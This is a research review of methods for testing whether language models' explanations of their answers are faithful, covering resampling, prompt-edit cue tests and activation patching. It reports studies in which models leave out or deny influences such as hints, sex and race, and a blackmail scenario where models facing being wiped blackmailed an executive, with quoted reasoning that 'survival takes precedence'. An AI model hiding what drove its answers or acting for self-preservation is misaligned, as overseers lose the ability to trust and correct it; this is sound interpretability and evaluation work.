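Replays can reveal effects that a comparison of groups misses. Chatzi and colleagues had the same model invent 114 people, and the men and women had the same median income. When the researchers changed each person's sex and replayed the rest, income stayed the same or fell for most people changed from male to female, and stayed the same or rose for most people changed from female to male.

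If nobody saved the random numbers used to generate a text, Ravfogel and colleagues can use the model's probabilities to draw sets of random numbers that would have produced it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses replay to generate versions of a student's writing that would earn a different score but otherwise stay close to the original.

### Rerunning from the middle of the reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a tester can keep the text up to a chosen sentence and sample new continuations from there. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this for 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, it compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept the sentence with the answers from continuations where the model wrote something different instead. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final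 answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance as the change it makes to the probability of the model's original answer:

$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid s_1,\dots,s_t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_t$ are the steps so far. Du and colleagues estimated each probability from 50 continuations. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%, because it had found a wrong sign. The two sentences look equally important on the page. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps, the models did better than a simple baseline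 but much worse than the best score possible given the noise in the measurements.

They also found that when a small model was allowed to think at length, the share of its responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That goes too far. If a student never makes mistakes in long division, it is certain before she starts that she will get the right answer, but she still needs the working to get it. Bogdan and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing sentences that set the direction of the reasoning from computations that earlier sentences have made inevitable but that the answer still requires.

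*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) objects that these studies measure where a piece of reasoning leads, but not whether the model would have done as well by starting afresh. If a fresh start with the same amount of text would reach the answer 94% of the time, then the step that found the wrong sign only corrected the model's own earlier mistake, though it would still be a cause of the answer on that run.

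Another difficulty is that a model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often recover the correct answer from other steps after the researchers altered an important one. To keep a deleted idea from returning, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled repeatedly until it stayed out of the text.

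They used this method to test a reason that models had given for their own behavior. Four open models played an email assistant that discovers that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. When a model blackmailed him, its reasoning sometimes included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect.

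This is good evidence that writing about survival did not drive the blackmail. It is weaker evidence that the threat of being wiped had no effect on the models' decisions, because the threat was still in the prompt and could have influenced them without appearing in what they wrote. Macar and colleagues accept that the model's internal states may not match what it writes.

The effect of a replacement sentence also depended on where it came from. Sentences the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on average, while sentences with similar meanings that the model produced when resampled had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. A tester who inserts her own sentence and sees no change may have shown only that the model is unaffected by text it would not have produced.

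In another experiment, they took reasoning that had followed a professor's hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and put varying amounts of it into a prompt without the hint. The more they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. They conclude that a hint influences many small steps in the reasoning. However, reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably also make that answer more likely as more of it was included. A more direct sign of the hint's influence is that the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

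Their study of résumés shows that a stated reason can be real but incomplete. When Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate, sentences calling the candidate overqualified made it more likely to refuse. Changing only the name, from a stereotypically White man's to a Black woman's, changed how often the model wrote various sentences. Those changes accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the link was statistically significant for only five of eight résumés. A model that cites overqualification may therefore be giving a real reason while leaving out the name's influence on which considerations came up.

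### When a rerun is not the same run

Language models often give different replies to the same prompt even when they always take the most likely token, which should make every reply the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with the randomness switched off. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

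The cause was the way servers group requests from different users into batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly alter the total, and that order depends on the size of the batch. Occasionally the difference is enough to change which token ranks highest. When Thinking Machines made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slowed the model down, with one test taking 42 seconds instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of processors also affect the output, and that small early differences can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought. A tester who sees an answer change after an edit should therefore run the unedited prompt several times too, even with the randomness switched off.

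Testers who use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, have less control. The developer may update the model without changing its name, so a rerun a month later may use different weights. Some developers show only a summary of the reasoning, or hide it entirely, so testers can't resample it from a chosen sentence. They can still compare answers with and without a cue if they run both versions at about the same time.

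A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Rerunning doesn't solve this, because every run contains the same clues. For example, an inbox that holds both a shutdown notice and proof of the responsible executive's affair looks contrived. Psychologists have the same problem with demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what a study is testing. A model that starts afresh each time can't grow suspicious through repetition, as people may have done in the choice-blindness experiments, but its training data may have included descriptions of similar tests.

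The problem is worst when the cue reveals the test, because the measured effect then includes the model's reaction to recognising a test. Testers can disguise the cue and check whether the effect persists. They can also ask the model in a separate session whether the prompt looks like a test, without alerting it in the sessions being measured. Psychologists can't ask a participant beforehand whether she suspects a test without making her suspicious.

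### Does the variability undermine the tests?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because models' answers vary so much. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified assumptions behind such tests. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Another is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues think neither assumption holds for language models, whose answers can change from run to run or after a trivial edit to the input.

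This objection is strong against any test that relies on a single run, but much weaker against a comparison of many runs with and without a cue. That comparison needs neither assumption, because it measures how often one model gives an answer under two conditions. Since trivial edits can also change a model's answers, the comparison needs a control, such as adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the irrelevant sentence shifts the answers by 5 points and the expert's sentence shifts them by 70, the expert's supposed opinion probably matters.

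The objection still applies to claims about the process behind an answer, though randomness isn't the main reason. Two deterministic programs that sort lists by different methods but return the same results violate the first assumption.

Herrewijnen and colleagues are also right that explanations vary from run to run, so a tester should collect many of them. Suppose only 3 of the 27 explanations for answering X mention the expert. If we again treat the percentages as exact, at least 21 of those answers depended on the cue, so at least 18 explanations left out a cue that the answer depended on.

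## What do edits to the prompt show about a model's explanation?

A tester who edits a prompt and reruns the model learns whether the edited feature changed the answer. To test the explanation, she must also check whether it mentions that feature. Each edit then falls into one of four cases.

| | Explanation mentions the feature | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Edit changed the answer | Influence disclosed | Influence omitted |
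| Edit did not change the answer | Feature wrongly credited | Feature rightly left out |

Nisbett and Wilson reported both kinds of mistake in people. Participants overlooked word pairs that had influenced them, and said that a passage by Updike had influenced them when it had no detectable effect.

Some tests use only the top row, so a model could pass them by mentioning everything in the prompt. Cheah and colleagues avoid this by calculating the correlation between influence and mention across all four cases. Suppose 50 edits changed a model's answers and 50 did not, and its explanations mention the edited feature in 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. The correlation is

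$$\phi = \frac{30 \times 40 - 20 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 40 \times 60}} \approx 0.41$$

A model that mentions the feature equally often whether or not it mattered scores 0, and one that makes no mistakes scores 1.

### Cues that point to an answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test, which adds a cue to the prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the cue makes the model switch its answer and the explanation doesn't report the cue, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues explain in an online summary of their work. The method exposed many unfaithful explanations. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work in which some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one.

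A denial like that is false, but an explanation that omits the cue may contain no false statement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That could be right if the hint makes the model focus on certain considerations and the model reports them. But if the explanation presents the facts of the question as enough to settle the answer, the run without the cue is evidence against it, because the model gave a different answer from the same facts.

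Cue tests work only on models that follow cues. Mayne and colleagues say that leading models no longer follow cues as older ones did, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Resisting cues is an improvement, but it leaves the top row of the table empty, so the test can no longer show whether a model discloses what influenced its answer.

Cues still sway some recent open models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Some prompts were exam questions with a cue such as a professor's opinion or a check mark beside one option. Others were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's opinion added as the cue. For each model and kind of prompt, the researchers selected 150 cases in which the cue had raised the frequency of the suggested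 answer by at least 50 percentage points, and 150 in which that frequency had changed by at most 15 points.

They then asked the models why they had answered as they did. On exam questions where the cue had mattered, Qwen3-8B credited it 9% of the time and Qwen3.5-397B did so 38% of the time. On the Reddit posts, both models almost never credited the user's opinion.

### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

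In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues tried to improve disclosure by training Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with rewards for mentioning an inserted word when it had changed the decision and leaving it out when it had not. The correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If a model made both kinds of mistake equally often, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that about 77% of its explanations were right.

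They also trained copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had mattered. These copies detected an influence about as well, scoring 0.54 and 0.55, but when asked for an explanation, they often still wrote that the word had not affected their decision. A model's failure to mention an influence is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect the influence.

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank objected in 2024 that many tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, a point Cheah and colleagues mention. This is a good objection when the tests are used to support claims about a model's process, since different processes can produce the same answers and explanations. It is much weaker for claims that an input made a difference, because those claims are about how the answer would change if the input changed.

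Training makes the objection more serious, because a model can make its explanations and decisions match by changing either one. Cheah and colleagues determined which words mattered before training began and didn't measure how much training changed the models' decisions. They accept that some of the improvement may come from changed decisions rather than better disclosure.

### Measuring the effect of each concept

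A model's answer can be influenced by details already in the question as well as by cues the tester adds. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never sex.

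To measure such effects systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then compared the probability of each answer $y$ before the edit, $P(y)$, with its probability after, $P'(y)$:

$$CE = \sum_y P'(y) \ln \frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

The causal effect $CE$ is zero if the edit changes nothing. For the nurses it is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If a concept has several possible edits, $CE$ is the average over them. The effect implied by the explanations is the share of them that treat the concept as influential. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the causal and implied effects across its concepts. Since each question has only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information from similar questions.

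In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man double-checked the oven. The question was who was generally incompetent.

| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 explanations citing it | Effect on GPT-4o | GPT-4o explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
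| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models almost always answered that the question could not be settled, because the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both models often named the man asking for help, although his action was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the models to avoid giving a definite answer when a question mentions a social group. The models' explanations left out this influence, and GPT-4o scored −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 despite the same omission, because its explanations did cite the concept that most affected its answers. An explanation can therefore score well despite the omission that a user would most want to know about.

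Across 30 questions about social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. With so few questions, the ranking is uncertain, and GPT-4o's score of 0.56 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86.

Changing one concept at a time can also produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer patients' records, one edit changed a woman's age to between 30 and 39 but kept the statement that she had reached menopause at 40 or later. If the model's answer changes, the contradiction, rather than her age, may be the cause.

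### Does the explanation help to predict the model?

Mayne and colleagues avoided most impossible cases by using existing records. Six of their seven datasets are tables describing people such as patients, employees and bank customers, so they could look for pairs of records that already differed in only one or two features. The seventh consists of dilemmas for self-driving cars. A model answers the first case of a pair and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer to the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

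$$NSG = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, eliminating about 35% of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs. Overall, every model's explanations improved predictions of its answers, with gains of 11 to 37%. The average gain was 43% for predictions about diabetes but only 6% for the driving dilemmas, where the explanations of six models, including all four Gemma 3 models, made predictions worse. No explanation could have raised the gain to 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting its most common answer would have given a gain of 78%, while its explanations gave 36%.

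Some of the gain may have little to do with faithfulness. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often answers would change. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 18% with the explanation. An explanation might reduce these errors just by making the decision sound settled.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, and between 5 and 15% of explanations were. This definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

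The researchers give GPT-5.2's answer to the dilemma about four men and four women as an example. In the full transcript, GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving, and Claude Opus 4.5 appealed to a principle against taking active measures. Yet both swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. GPT-5.2's "generally" allows for exceptions, but any exception here would have to depend on the victims' sex, because nothing else had changed. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it was choosing arbitrarily. That explanation could be perfectly faithful, but only repeated runs could confirm it.

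Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000, citing her job as an executive. It then predicted the opposite for a black, divorced woman whose record was otherwise the same. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out at least one influence. Both features changed at once, so the pair doesn't show which one mattered. Using real records makes the cases more natural, but it doesn't always let the tester isolate a single cause.

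### Looking for causes that nobody planted

All these tests start with a feature the tester has chosen. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system called CHIVE that looks for causes nobody specified in advance. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each experiment it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge then checks whether the experiments support the conclusion.

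In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with the function randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the inputs to "a" and "b". Renaming just one input also removed most of the errors, so the mistake depended largely on having both names. Other experiments ruled out plausible alternative causes, such as the surrounding code, since Gemma still made the mistake when the function appeared alone.

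Another case resembles the stocking table. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and in its chain of thought it said the show had been a big hit. When the show was last, the model picked it in only four. The show's fame may still have helped, and putting a little-known show first would test that.

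CHIVE can find only causes that the investigating model tests. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured results as ground truth. For their main evaluation, they removed between a third and two thirds of the test items because the suspected cause was too vague. Their main results therefore mostly concern behaviour with a clear cause.

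They used these results to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models learned to do this about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts and did no better when given tools for reading activations. The training also helped with cues, which it had not covered. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the user's opinion from a Reddit post would change its verdict. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where the removal did change its verdict and 9% of those where it did not. Qwen3.5-397B still said so in only 11% of the cases where the removal changed its verdict.

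Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Qwen3-8B's explanations now credited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had mattered, but also in 82% of the cases where it had not, so the first figure alone would overstate their accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B did better, at 61% and 31%.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped other models predict the results of edits. The untrained models' explanations didn't help at all. The trained models' explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they confidently described effects that often didn't exist. The researchers suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. Mayne's models classified cases from a short list of features, while the behaviours in CHIVE were oddities and mistakes on open-ended prompts. People may show a similar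 difference, since renters choosing from a table of attributes explained their choices far better than shoppers at the stocking table.

### Could another model explain it as well?

Mayne and colleagues also ran an observer comparison, in which they replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then remeasured the gain. Models' own explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families.

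The advantage is consistent but small, and a case from the employee records shows how it can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that one employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Sonnet stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. When the researchers switched to a record with longer service and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors correctly anticipated each model's answer when they saw that model's own explanation, but got it wrong when they saw the other model's.

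This is good evidence that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them. However, the outsiders were explaining their own decisions, not the other model's, and hadn't seen how the other model decided other cases. Nisbett and Wilson's observers had a similar disadvantage, while Morris and colleagues' observers saw all 100 of a person's choices.

Karvonen and colleagues gave the outsider much more information. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of how edits affected Qwen's behaviour, then asked both to predict the effects of new edits on Qwen. Llama did as well as Qwen. When they repeated the experiment with examples of Llama's behaviour, Llama had no advantage either. In earlier work, Felix Binder and colleagues found no advantage in a cue test in 2024, but Belinda Li and colleagues found one in 2026 with the same Qwen and Llama models.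 Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, and suggest that an advantage might appear in their broader task only with more training data.

The two observer comparisons also used different tasks: Mayne's models wrote free explanations of their decisions, while Karvonen's answered yes or no about a single edit. Both results could be right if models know things about their own habits that an outsider can learn from enough examples. Mayne and colleagues accept that models may have learned such things in training, without observing their own decisions as they make them. A test closer to the human experiment would compare the model's explanations of new decisions with those written by an outsider who had studied many of its earlier ones.

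## How does activation patching test an explanation?

Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run and measuring the change in output. It is the most common way for a tester with white-box access to intervene directly in the processing between input and answer. Editing a prompt shows which inputs changed the answer, but little about that processing.

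### Two prompts and three runs

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, illustrates patching with two prompts about landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The tester runs both prompts and saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, called the source run. She then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activations at one layer and one token with those from the source run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

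Researchers usually measure the gap $G$ between the two answers' scores before the model converts those scores into probabilities. The numbers here are invented.

| Run | Score for Paris | Score for Rome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (Eiffel Tower) | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Base (Colosseum) | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Base with activations from the source | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The indirect effect is the change that the patch makes to the gap:

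$$IE = G_{\text{patched}} - G_{\text{base}} = 2 - (-4) = 6$$

It is the effect that the landmark has on the answer through the patched activations, while every other route still carries the Colosseum. If we consider only these two answers, the patch raises the probability of Paris from 2% to 88%. *Test, then Route* (2026) divides the effect by the whole difference between the two runs:

$$R = \frac{G_{\text{patched}} - G_{\text{base}}}{G_{\text{source}} - G_{\text{base}}} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

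A patch that moved the gap only from −4 to −1 would leave the answer at Rome, but $R$ would show that the gap had moved more than a third of the way. An $R$ of 0.75 doesn't mean other routes account for exactly the remaining 25%, because routes can interact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

The tester repeats the patch at other layers and tokens. At the last token, "in", patching an early layer should do little, because attention has not yet brought much information about the landmark to that token. Patching the last layer's output at that token always gives an $R$ of exactly 1, because the model computes its next token only from that output (Tanyel and Ayvaz, *Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). Patching the layers in between shows roughly where the information arrives.

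### Deletion, attribution and classifiers

Deleting a component, by setting its output to zero or to an average, tests whether the model needs it. Suppose one component signals that the sentence is about to name a place. Deleting it might make both answers wrong, but patching it would change nothing, because its output is the same for both landmarks. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what is being tested. Deletion can also make an important component seem unnecessary if a backup mechanism compensates for its loss.

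Attribution scores estimate how much each part of an input or a model contributed to an output. Attribution patching, for instance, estimates the indirect effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the gap changes as each activation changes slightly:

$$IE \approx \nabla G \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer and token. One calculation gives estimates for every layer and token, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each, or 1,200 runs for 30 layers and 40 tokens. But the estimate assumes that the gap keeps changing at the same rate as the activation changes. This assumption can fail, because a slight change to an activation may do nothing while the full change flips the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore recommends using the estimates to find candidates and checking those with exact patching.

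A classifier reads information from a model's activations without changing them. Ferrara's classifiers could distinguish altered runs from sham runs even though the model's own answers did not, so information can be present in activations without affecting a given output. Patching does change the output, but that alone doesn't show what the activations represent. Eftekharizadeh warns that inserting activations from another run may change an explanation regardless of what they represent.

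### Do an answer and its explanation depend on the same activations?

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used patching to compare an answer with the explanation that followed it. They replaced a few words in a question so that the right answer changed, then restored the original activations at one layer and token at a time. For each patch, they measured how far the probability of the model's original answer recovered, and did the same for the words of its explanation. This gave two tables of effects, $C_a$ for the answer and $C_e$ for the explanation. Their measure, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity between them:

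$$CaF = \frac{C_a \cdot C_e}{\lVert C_a \rVert \, \lVert C_e \rVert}$$

Suppose that patches at four places have effects of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on the answer. If each patch's effect on the explanation is a tenth of its effect on the answer, the score is 1. If the effects on the explanation are in the reverse order, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.13.

They tested six versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The models had to answer common-sense questions, decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and decide whether a statement is illogical.

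| Model | Common sense | Follows or contradicts | Illogical statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| The same, trained for chat | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 9 billion | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| The same, trained for chat | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| The same, trained for chat | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that chat training tends to make explanations more faithful. The chat models scored higher every time, but they answered without examples, while the other models first saw three worked examples, so some of the difference could come from the prompts.

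An older test of the same kind compares scores from SHAP, an attribution method that averages a model's output over many versions of the input with parts missing. The two tests can disagree sharply. On the common-sense questions, the SHAP version gave the smallest chat model 0.74 and the largest 0.15, while Causal Faithfulness gave them 0.25 and 0.37. Yeo and colleagues prefer patching, partly because it ranked the replaced words above the rest in nearly 95% of cases, while SHAP was much less consistent. But patching measures the effect of undoing that same replacement, so the replaced words were bound to rank highly.

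*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) raises the more serious objection that such tests ignore what the shared activations represent. Suppose a model follows the expert's sentence and then writes, "I disregarded the expert." Both the answer and the denial could depend heavily on activations at the expert's sentence, so a false explanation could get a high score. A true explanation could get a low score if the model produced it from a stored fact about itself. The score is therefore evidence about whether the answer and the explanation share parts of their computation, and only indirect evidence about whether the explanation is faithful.

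In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an explanation's content. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing a hint would change its answer to a multiple-choice question, and penalised it for changing its ordinary answers. Then they patched activations between questions where the hint mattered and questions where it did not. Patches that shifted the model's answer more also tended to shift its claim about the hint more, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and tokens.

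The same activations could still feed two separate computations, since the model has to read the question for both tasks. But the correlation was only 0.53 in a copy trained without the penalty, which also had to read the question. Some answers from the copy trained with the penalty still changed. Where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it described the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though its training examples had described only the old behaviour. The copy trained without the penalty described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

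### Do the concepts in an explanation affect the answer?

Bhan and colleagues use another model to list the concepts that an explanation names as important. They then look for each concept in the activations of the model that wrote the explanation. The faithfulness score is the share of named concepts that pass the test.

The researchers use two versions of the test, only one of which changes the model's activations. In that version, a model sorts news articles or legal documents into categories. To represent a concept such as "business", the researchers average the activations for texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. They then subtract increasing amounts of this difference from the activations at the last token of a new text and measure how the probability of the model's chosen category changes. A concept passes if the change is statistically reliable and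 in the expected direction.

The other version uses two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. If the explanation names Ingmar Bergman, the researchers check whether they can decode his name from the activations. Finding it suggests that the model had identified the director, but the model might still have reached "Sweden" through a direct association with the film. A stronger test would replace the activations representing Bergman with those for a Japanese director and see whether the answer changed to Japan.

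The table gives the average scores for explanations of correct answers.

| Model | Director-type questions (decoding only) | News (intervention) | Legal documents (intervention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61% | 96% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 69% | 74% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 87% | 95% |

The scores rise with Gemma model size only in the first column. Mistral's explanations did much better than Gemma's on legal documents, so a score on one task doesn't reliably predict the score on another.

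Subtracting a named concept's pattern gives better evidence that the concept influenced the answer than shared locations do. However, the pattern for "business" may also contain related concepts such as money or particular companies, and subtracting it would remove those too. The score also doesn't account for omissions, so an explanation that names one influential concept but leaves out the expert's sentence can score 100%. This test therefore complements cue tests but can't replace them.

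### The replacement value and the layer

The result also depends on how the tester disrupts the original run. Some researchers add random noise to the words being studied, then restore activations to see which ones repair the answer. When Yeo and colleagues added noise to the illogical statements, the smallest chat model became about equally likely to give either answer. When they replaced the words with a logical statement instead, the two probabilities swapped. A patch applied after noise may help by undoing the general disruption, so its effect is harder to attribute to a particular piece of information.

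A successful patch can also be evidence about something other than what the researchers wanted to test. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features from a model's activations on a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning and inserted them into its activations on a plain prompt. This made the correct answers to maths problems more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models. But the step-by-step prompt contained three worked examples, and the features came from its last token, before the model had written any reasoning. The worked examples evidently supplied something useful, but the experiment didn't test whether the steps a model writes are the ones it uses.

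Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, tested written reasoning steps and found that the result depended on which layer they patched. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 256 additions of three-digit numbers, with the reasoning written out in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the text included "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641. For this step, the model gave the sum that matched the edited number only 21.1% of the time, so it seems to have made little use of the written step.

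When Kang and colleagues made the same change by patching activations at a single layer, patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered sum, while patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the original. Late patches probably fail because the model has already computed the answer by then. The researchers suspect that early patches fail because the model detects the inconsistency and shifts its attention away from the altered number.

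To check this, the researchers edited the text again but forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from ordinary additions. The altered sum appeared 73.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the patterns came from other edited additions. Forcing the attention therefore did not by itself cause the increase.

The 21.1% figure describes what the model does when its reasoning contains an error. The 73.3% figure is probably a better guide to how much the model relies on the step in an ordinary run, although the forced combination of text and attention is artificial. The model may also notice an edited step without following it. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after edits to various steps, it pointed out and corrected the error in 44 of the 60 continuations they read.

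### Activations that never occur naturally

A patched run can contain a combination of activations that no prompt would produce. Suppose a model's activations at some point consist of two numbers that always lie within a circle of radius 1. One run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first number from the first run and the second number from the second run gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching individual numbers will eventually produce such combinations for almost any shape the natural activations form. They also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural activations.

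This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later computation. If the new combination activates a pathway that ordinary runs don't use, though, the output may change as the tester predicted but for the wrong reason.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a tiny network that copies its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and combines them:

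$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The network never uses $h_1$, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. We can patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, but only along the direction that raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The average of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is 2.5 for an input of 5 and 0.5 for an input of 1, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, although $h_3$ still carries the old input. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their full values from the other run, 5 and 0, would have left the output at 1.

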